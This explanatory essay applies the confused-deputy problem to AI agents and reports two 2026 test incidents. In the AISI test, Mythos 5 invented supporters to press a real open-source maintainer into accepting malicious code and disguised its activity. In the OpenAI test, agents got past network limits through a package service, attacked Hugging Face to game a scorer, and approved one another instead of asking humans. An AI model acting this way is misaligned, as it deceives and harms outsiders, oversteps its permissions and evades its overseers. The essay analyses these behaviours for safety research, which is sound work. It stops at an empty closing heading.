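# AI Systems That Gain Authority by Getting People, Services and Other Agents to Act for Them

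## What a confused deputy is, and what changes when the AI is the one asking

In computer security, a deputy is a person, service or program that holds authority and acts at another's request. A confused deputy uses its authority for a requester who lacks it, without knowing that it shouldn't. Security engineers first applied the idea to ordinary software and more recently to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run code, send messages or make purchases. In most writing that applies the idea to AI agents, the agent is the deputy and an outsider misleads it.

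An AI model that isn't allowed to do something can also ask a person, an automated service or another agent that is. This matters most when the model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developers or users intend, whether or not it has lasting goals of its own. Developers usually guard against such a model by restricting what it is allowed to do itself, but it can get around those restrictions by asking a deputy to act for it.

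### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler translated source code into a form the machine could run, and Tymshare kept it in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also had it record statistics on which language features people used, in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

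SYSX also held the company's billing file, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked only the compiler's rights, found the license and opened the file, even though the user had no right to write to it. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

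Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and they all fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse all of SYSX, because some users who name a file there have legitimate access to it. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's account it became wrong when the compiler received its license. An engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem.

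The problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not state which one a given write relied on. The user supplied a name, the license supplied a right, and the operating system combined them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces confused deputies to this separation between naming a resource and having the right to use it. When names and rights are passed separately, a deputy can apply one party's right to a target that another party chose. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started, Alan Karp writes, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He adds that people who look for a bug in the deputy have misunderstood the problem.

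### Permission, authority and ambient authority

Hardy's user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the file changed because of what the user typed. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a party may do directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file but Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions haven't changed.

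An administrator can read Bob's permissions off a list, but his authority also depends on how Alice behaves. An analyst who assumes the worst of everyone can count a resource as within Bob's reach whenever some chain of permitted contacts connects him to it. This sets a safe upper limit on Bob's authority but can overstate it. A tighter limit requires knowing how the parties along the chain behave, for instance that Alice never forwards passwords. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority for a small programming language and distinguished these two kinds of limit.

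The check in Hardy's story passed because of ambient authority. Miller and colleagues use this term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The authority applies automatically to whatever the program does, whoever asked for the action. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when a suitable person walks up. Miller and Shapiro give the example of an everyday Unix command, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, which copies one file to another. The user gives the program only the two file names, so the program must find and open the files itself, and it has to run with access to every file the user might have named.

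Tymshare tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not cover the company's access mechanisms for things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it.

### The condition in symbols

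Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the pattern in terms of a graph of permissions. With the letters adapted to a model that does the asking, it comes to this:

$$(m,t)\notin R, \qquad (d,t)\in R, \qquad d \text{ acts on } t \text{ because } m \text{ asked.}$$

Here $R$ is the set of pairs of a party and a resource that the party may use. The requester is $m$, the deputy is $d$, and the target is $t$, which might be a file, a code repository or a bank account. So $m$ may not use $t$, but $d$ may, and $m$'s request causes $d$ to act. In Hardy's story, $m$ is the user, $d$ is the compiler and $t$ is the billing file.

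The causal clause comes from *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), which also attaches an operation to each resource in the pairs, so that a right to read a file does not count as a right to write to it. Without the clause, the condition would hold every time an administrator did something as routine as opening a file that some user could not open. The clause also means that an investigator needs the history of the action as well as the list of permissions to find a confused deputy. Gallo observes that checking whether $d$ holds a right gives the same result whether $d$ uses it within the task that conferred it or because of an unrelated request.

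### The agent as deputy and the agent as requester

Most work on AI agents puts the agent in the place of $d$. Siu and colleagues imagine an employee who has no access to the personnel database asking an office agent that does for everyone's salary, and the agent provides it. More often the requester is an attacker who uses prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a model processes both instructions and data as text to continue, so engineers may never be able to remove the weakness and should limit the damage it can do.

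*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message includes text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the read-only restriction is lost in the handoff. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment service pays. The service can confirm who called it, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

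If the first agent produces the payment request unprompted, without the email, the rest of the sequence runs as before. The delegation chain (the sequence of people and agents through which a task and its authority pass) still ends at a service that checks the last caller's credential and finds it valid. But a filter that screens incoming text for planted instructions is now useless, because nobody planted any. The requester is also an insider with an account and a legitimate assignment, and the other parties are used to acting on its messages.

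*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, describes this reversed case, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent mistakes the request for a sanctioned instruction. The framework adds that the pattern is not specific to AI and can circumvent many kinds of process. Formal work has been slower to include it. Siu and colleagues have a separate category, agentic misalignment, for an agent that pursues objectives it generated itself, and they acknowledge that their framework does not fully address delegation between agents. A misaligned agent that asks a more privileged one to act falls between their definitions.

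### People, services and other agents

A model may need a person to approve a payment, reset a password or accept a change to some code. Deceiving or pressuring the person to get this is social engineering. The pressure can be slight. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) mentions a human who rubber-stamps an action because the agent has framed it as urgent.

Whether a deceived person is a deputy in Hardy's sense is open to dispute. The compiler failed because it had no way to specify which authority it was using. A person can ask who is making the request, inspect what is on offer and refuse, but a deceived person doesn't know the truth about the requester or the purpose. On a strict reading, social engineering is therefore a different problem with a similar outcome. The wider reading has a precedent among specialists, since *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro,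 2005) applies one principle of least authority to people in organizations and to objects inside programs. The wider reading is also more useful for AI safety, where the concern is how much a model can bring about, because a fooled employee adds to that just as a badly designed compiler does.

Automated services are the deputies most like Hardy's compiler. They include the registries that distribute software packages and the build pipelines that fetch, test and release code, often with their own credentials. Flattery and false urgency do not affect a service with fixed rules, but it will give the same answer to all requesters its rules do not distinguish, even if a human clerk would find the request odd.

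Another agent can weigh a request in context, as a clerk might, but Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to trust the requests it receives. They also describe a variant in which the requester configures and launches its own deputy, which can happen only in systems that let agents create sub-agents.

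Existing threat lists tend to put these cases in separate categories. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists an agent's manipulation of people under agent behavior and the confused deputy under access control. That division stops making sense when the model is the one making the request, because it can gain access by manipulating a person.

### A test for confusion

The condition in symbols also holds in exchanges where nothing has gone wrong. Most contributors to an open-source project cannot change its code themselves, so they submit a proposed change, called a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. When the maintainer accepts a good change because a contributor submitted it, every clause of the condition holds. Gallo can exclude some of these cases by defining a party's privileges to include what it is entitled to cause as well as what it may do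 itself. That works when someone has settled the entitlement beforehand. A maintainer settles it while judging a particular change from a particular contributor, and the quality of that judgment depends on the information the maintainer has.

We therefore have to consider what the deputy knew, mainly by asking whether it would have acted if it had known who was asking and why. An automated service such as a compiler knows nothing, so we ask instead whether the people who gave it its authority would have allowed the action. Tymshare's engineers would not have let a user overwrite the billing file.

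An honest request for approval does not create a confused deputy. When an agent tells its supervisor what it wants to do and why, then waits for an answer, it is seeking something it could not do alone. This is how oversight is supposed to work, and a rule that discouraged such requests would make agents less safe. A person who knowingly helps a model act against its developers is an accomplice rather than a confused deputy, because better information would not have prevented the act.

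In other related attacks, no deputy lends its authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy, which keeps its credential and uses it itself, separately from token theft, in which an attacker takes the credential and uses it from somewhere else. A direct break-in exploits a fault that makes a component break its rules, whereas Hardy's operating system followed its rules exactly. Miller and Shapiro made the same complaint about the operating systems of 2003, which worked as specified while viruses spread through them. Real incidents can combine these patterns. For example, an agent might get a service to run its code and then steal the service's credentials.

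The test has borderline cases. Suppose a maintainer refuses AI-written contributions on principle and a model hides that it is an AI. The maintainer counts as confused even if the code is harmless, which seems right, since a maintainer has the authority to choose whom to work with. A tired reviewer is a harder case. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. A reviewer in that state may have every relevant fact on the screen and approve without taking it in. If the reviewer would have refused after reading properly, they still count as confused, though the test doesn't distinguish an agent that caused the fatigue from one that merely benefited from it.

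### Why limits on permissions do not limit authority

A developer who wants to contain a model typically removes pairs from $R$: no access to the production servers, no access to the payment system, no right to publish code. Suppose that $R$ also records who may send messages to whom. In the worst case, the model's authority then extends to every target $t$ at the end of an unbroken chain

$$(m,d_1),\ (d_1,d_2),\ \ldots,\ (d_k,t)\ \in R,$$

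where $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the deputies along the way. Deleting $(m,t)$ leaves such chains intact. If the model has open internet access, $d_1$ can be almost anyone with an inbox. What then stands between the model and the target is the conduct of the deputies, over which the developer may have no control.

The confused deputy, an old problem in access control, bears on catastrophic risk because an AI may be able to get others to do what it lacks permission to do itself. Safety researchers worry, among other things, about a model copying itself to outside servers and about populations of agents taking over shared infrastructure. No careful developer would give a model the permissions for either, but some people, services and other agents have them, and many of these routinely act on requests.

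A successful request also leaves a misleading record. Laundering of authority means getting a deputy to carry out an action so that it looks like the deputy's own legitimate act. *Accountable partial understanding* notes that the result may be formally authorized and still violate what the organization intended. An auditor who reads the log finds a permitted action by a permitted party. A chain-of-thought monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, could in principle detect the plan where it originates, but only if someone is running the monitor on the requester.

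A model doesn't need long-term plans to exploit a confused deputy. Hardy reports no motive for the user who typed (SYSX)BILL, and the billing records were lost regardless. Lasting goals would make a model more dangerous, since it could cultivate a deputy over many tasks, but a model can make the same request just to get around a missing permission in its current task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* reaches a similar view of agents that tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. It attributes the deception to persistence at the assigned task, without any instruction to deceive, and leaves open how far the agents believed the people were real.

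## The test agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept its code

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted a pull request and tried to win over the project's maintainer by inventing several people who supported the change. The agent was working on a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

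### The test

AISI measures how well models can hack by giving them challenges in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In this test, an agent worked alone over many steps to retrieve a "flag", a protected piece of data somewhere in the network. AISI wanted to compare an existing range with a new one, so it ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems.

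AISI left the internet connection on because human attackers have one and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. Both choices were common practice in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. The public cannot get the models in this configuration.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs for Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of them.

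| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about one run in five. The figure of 19 overstates how scattered the incident was, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Elsewhere, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and left accounts for them, which later agents found and used. In another run, an automated update service executed an agent's code. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but they had little need to because they had an open internet connection.

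### The pull request

The flag was inside the simulated network, but the agent in the most serious run looked for a way in from outside. It searched GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It found two developers who had nothing to do with the test and decided they were part of it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

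The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. It submitted a change that contained malicious code and used the identities to press a maintainer to approve it. It also sent messages and files directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent, and left prompt injections where it expected other coding agents to read them. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

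The agent tried to use developers' coding assistants as well as the maintainer to act for it. These assistants often have much of the developer's own access. This is the familiar prompt-injection attack, except that the attacker is also an AI. The project had no connection to the exercise, so success would have put malicious code into public software without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

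The agent invented supporters to sway the maintainer's judgment. A maintainer often knows a contributor only through an online account, and can reasonably give some weight to what other users say about a change. If the contributor and those users are all the same agent, the request and the evidence for it come from one source. A maintainer who accepted the code on that basis would easily have met the test for a confused deputy, because the agent had given false answers about who was asking and why.

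### What stopped it

A GitHub user noticed the malicious code and said so publicly. Reuters reported in August 2026 that he was a student and that he began to doubt himself when challenged. The agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and it considered taking a new identity to continue. According to The Record, it also called the malicious content an accident and produced more endorsements from accounts it controlled. In one reply it wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair." Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent wrote this to the maintainer, although the wording would also suit a reply to the student.

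The maintainer refused the change. AISI also credits a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for such code. Unusual network traffic alerted AISI's security staff on July 28, and they ended all the runs within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had approached. AISI's investigations have found no resulting real-world harm.

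These ordinary precautions worked. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The student's doubt supports that judgment, because a challenge shook his confidence even though he was right about the code. Nobody can rerun the episode without his warning, so it's hard to know how much it influenced the maintainer's refusal.

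### AISI's explanations

AISI's first explanation is the agent's persistence. Persistence explains why the agent kept looking for new routes, but not why it treated deceiving strangers as one more technique. AISI says several features of its own test may have contributed to that.

In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks there is good reason to expect models to break rules more often when a task is nearly impossible. The faulty prompt may therefore have made the behavior more frequent, but some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

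The agent could reach real people because it had an open internet connection. AISI acknowledges that it accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The connection alone does not explain why the agent went out of bounds, since all 122 runs had it and 112 stayed within bounds.

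Finally, AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to a passage of its technical report quoted by Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had assumed that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as intended, might make such instructions unnecessary. The task did come with a list of out-of-scope targets, though no such list could name everyone on the internet. When questioned later, Mythos 5 occasionally cited the maintainer's absence from the list as a sign that the maintainer was a legitimate target.

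### Replaying the run with better information

AISI later tested how much the agent's information mattered. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the serious run and changed what the model knew. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers edited the summary to give the model facts as if it had learned them earlier in the run.

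The researchers started from the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which carried the agent's mistaken assumption forward as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

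They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system made up the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, from the same summaries, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

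With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The fall from 25 failures to 3 suggests that an explicit prohibition would have made a large difference in July, which partly supports AISI's worry about its missing instruction. Giving the model the facts alone made no difference, even when it could correctly state what followed from them. Three failures in 25 is still a high rate when the people at risk never agreed to take part. But developers usually put such rules in the prompt, where a model may give them more weight than in a summary of its own work. The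 replays also began with an attack already under way, so they are weak evidence of whether a clear rule at the start would have kept the agent from considering an attack.

Five models besides Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap between answers and conduct depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

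### Whether the model took the people to be real

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it misjudged its surroundings and might behave better toward people it knew to be real. If it would have acted the same way without that belief, the problem is more serious. AISI said in August that its analysis gave a mixed picture, and the agent's reasoning was inconsistent. At one point, iTnews reports, it concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it then treated the developers as part of the scenario.

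To examine how the model reached that conclusion, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real and catalogued 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the route the agent had found must be the intended one, and the person at the end of it must therefore be staged. Sometimes the model cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although 2026 was the actual year.

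All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model the researchers compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusion depends partly on what would let it continue its task. They suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions when doing so helped them finish tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to be sure.

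As an attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers saw this in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, where they asked it the same questions after every turn. Another model, Opus 5, judged whether anything the agent had seen along the way justified the change. It found that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, pointed neither way in 6, and favored a link in 1.

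The maintainer really was simulated in the replays, so a model that noticed this would be right to say so. But Mythos 5 suggested in only 9% of these runs that its tools' responses might be simulated, so such correct guesses are unlikely to explain the trend. A harder problem is that all this evidence is text the model produced, either in its reasoning or in answer to questions, and neither reliably shows what determined its actions. An answer to a direct question may also come from a different part of its training than its conduct in the middle of a long task.

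The original record also includes a refusal to continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues attribute to a separate model that summarizes the agent's reasoning for human readers. Readers can easily mistake the refusal for hesitation by the agent. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of their replays, depending on the model.

The evidence therefore suggests that an honest mistake doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. A merely misinformed agent should have stopped when it got the facts, and this one didn't. It is still unknown whether, in July, anything in the model functioned as a settled belief about the maintainer. It may have had only a series of statements that suited whatever it was about to do.

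### How much to blame the setup

AISI regards the episode as serious. It had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering, and it considers this the clearest real-world case so far of autonomy and deception that nobody had specifically prompted. It is cautious about generalizing because the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

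Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the result was unsurprising given the setup. His post opens with "It happened again" and says that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic had disclosed three cases of Claude models entering real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the internet access in those cases to a misconfiguration, whereas AISI had provided it on purpose. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who praised AISI's work and saw a familiar pattern of "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in a way the wisher didn't expect.

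Willison's point is a reasonable criticism of the test. AISI gave hacking agents a hard task, an open internet connection and no rule about dealing with strangers, and it has since tightened its controls on internet access. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. But if the setup fully explained what happened, other models in a similar setup should behave much as Mythos 5 did.

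Järviniemi and colleagues checked this with 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model received a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went toward attacking a third party. The steps ranged from looking into the third party, through creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, to trying to deliver malicious code. The researchers also noted the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not completing an attack.

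| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
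| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Rates ranged from 0% to 60% in the same scenarios, so the setup can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might try if the target were easier or its skills improved. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6%. These two rates were closer together for the other models, which suggests that once they had created a fake identity, they generally went on to use it on a reviewer.

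Some of the figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly asserted in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet, although its attacks were outside the scope of the task in any case. The rates for the newest Anthropic models may be too low, because those models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment and might behave worse when they didn't. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of the runs where the researchers could read its full reasoning.

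Anthropic published its own assessment on October 23, the same day as AISI's follow-up. It did not use the test setup to excuse the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether its successors did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, and they are giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organization, for a separate review.

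## The OpenAI agents that used a package service and one another

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant to cut them off from each other. They reached the internet through an internal service that sent requests for them, and they used the same service to leave each other messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

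Two accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's investigation, which OpenAI also describes in a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examines what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

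### The test and the imagined scorer

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Like AISI, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

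Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

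### The package service as a deputy

The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. The service could reach the internet to download packages, but the agents could not. The agents found ways to make the service send requests to other addresses on their behalf.

OpenAI describes one agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. In the letters used earlier, $m$ is the agent, $d$ is the service and $t$ is the public internet. The agent supplied an address and the service supplied the connection, much as the user Hardy describes supplied a file name and the compiler supplied the right to write to that file.

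The package service also meets the test for a confused automated deputy. OpenAI had given it internet access only to download and install packages, and would not have let it carry other traffic for agents the company was trying to keep offline.

In Hardy's case, the operating system followed its rules exactly, whereas OpenAI says the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service, so this was partly a break-in. But the agents chose the destination and the service made the connection with its own authority, so they did not have to steal its access and use it from somewhere else.

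Hardy had warned that banning one sensitive file at a time would leave the others exposed, and OpenAI ran into a similar problem. Agents in training runs had reached the internet through the package service in May. After heavy agent activity brought the service down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could send. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early on July 8. OpenAI later removed the service from this research environment.

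Other services also acted for the agents. Some agents passed requests through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. At Hugging Face, an agent uploaded a dataset that controlled what a dataset-processing server would read. The server used its own access rights to read and return confidential information, including credentials for the company's production systems.

The agents also got the package service to store their own software under a trusted name. Any machine that later requested the trusted version could have received the agents' software instead, and the transfer would have looked like a routine download from an approved source. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the agents' software.

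### How one agent's assignments spread

The main message board began with one agent's request for help. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same package service, and left a note there. Others found the note and answered, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had given the agents no tool for talking to each other in these tests, but their permissions for installing packages were enough to let them exchange messages with every other agent on the service.

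About ten hours after the first note, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], with part of its name redacted. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly for work on making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board.

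Agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues drew 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received assignments descended from PHASEONE[big], an agent that OpenAI had not put in charge of anything. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, though even 15% would be a large share for an agent with no assigned authority.

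PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of its main coordinators. Another agent, called 38148c, found leaked credentials on July 10 and discovered early the next day how to extract data from the dataset server. After a third agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

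Assignments seem to explain only a small part of this rush. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
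| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping or empowering other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same goal as the others. Such an agent is closer to an accomplice than to a confused deputy, since it has correct information about who is asking and why.

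Agents depended on each other most clearly in experiments that could ruin an agent's run. Each agent had its own target software, a limited budget and one final submission, and some experiments put these at risk. PHASEONE[big] therefore often appointed a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay by two hours, but decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, arguing that the results would help hundreds.

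The volunteer controlled its own run and put it at risk because another agent asked. It understood the likely consequences, but it may have been confused about whether a coordinator on an unauthorized board had any authority over it. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken such requests as instructions. They also report a researcher's suggestion that OpenAI's training in collaboration could explain this, but they could not investigate it.

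### A peer's "GO" taken as authorization

The agents adopted a few signals to avoid disrupting each other's work. HOLD meant wait, GO meant proceed, and VETO blocked a proposal. These signals helped the agents manage shared tools, but some agents also treated them as permission to do things that nobody on the board had the right to allow.

OpenAI describes an agent that set out to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused after noting that its task was to exploit the assigned target and that it should not harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

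Neither agent had a right to attack Hugging Face, so unlike Hardy's story, this episode has no deputy with legitimate privileges. The confusion was about who could grant approval. The agent stopped when in doubt, as a well-behaved agent should, but it then accepted an answer from a peer that was also pursuing the attack, when a person at OpenAI could have told it not to continue.

OpenAI published only fragments of the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell whether it would have continued without the message. Many agents voiced doubts but continued. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

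Some agents also treated silence as approval. One announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody did. Another obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was allowed to try them, partly because nobody had posted a HOLD.

On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, not that the sender had a right to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization.

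The agents almost never considered asking a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting humans to what was happening, and none in which it tried. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. OpenAI says its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with, and it is building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

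### The agents that refused

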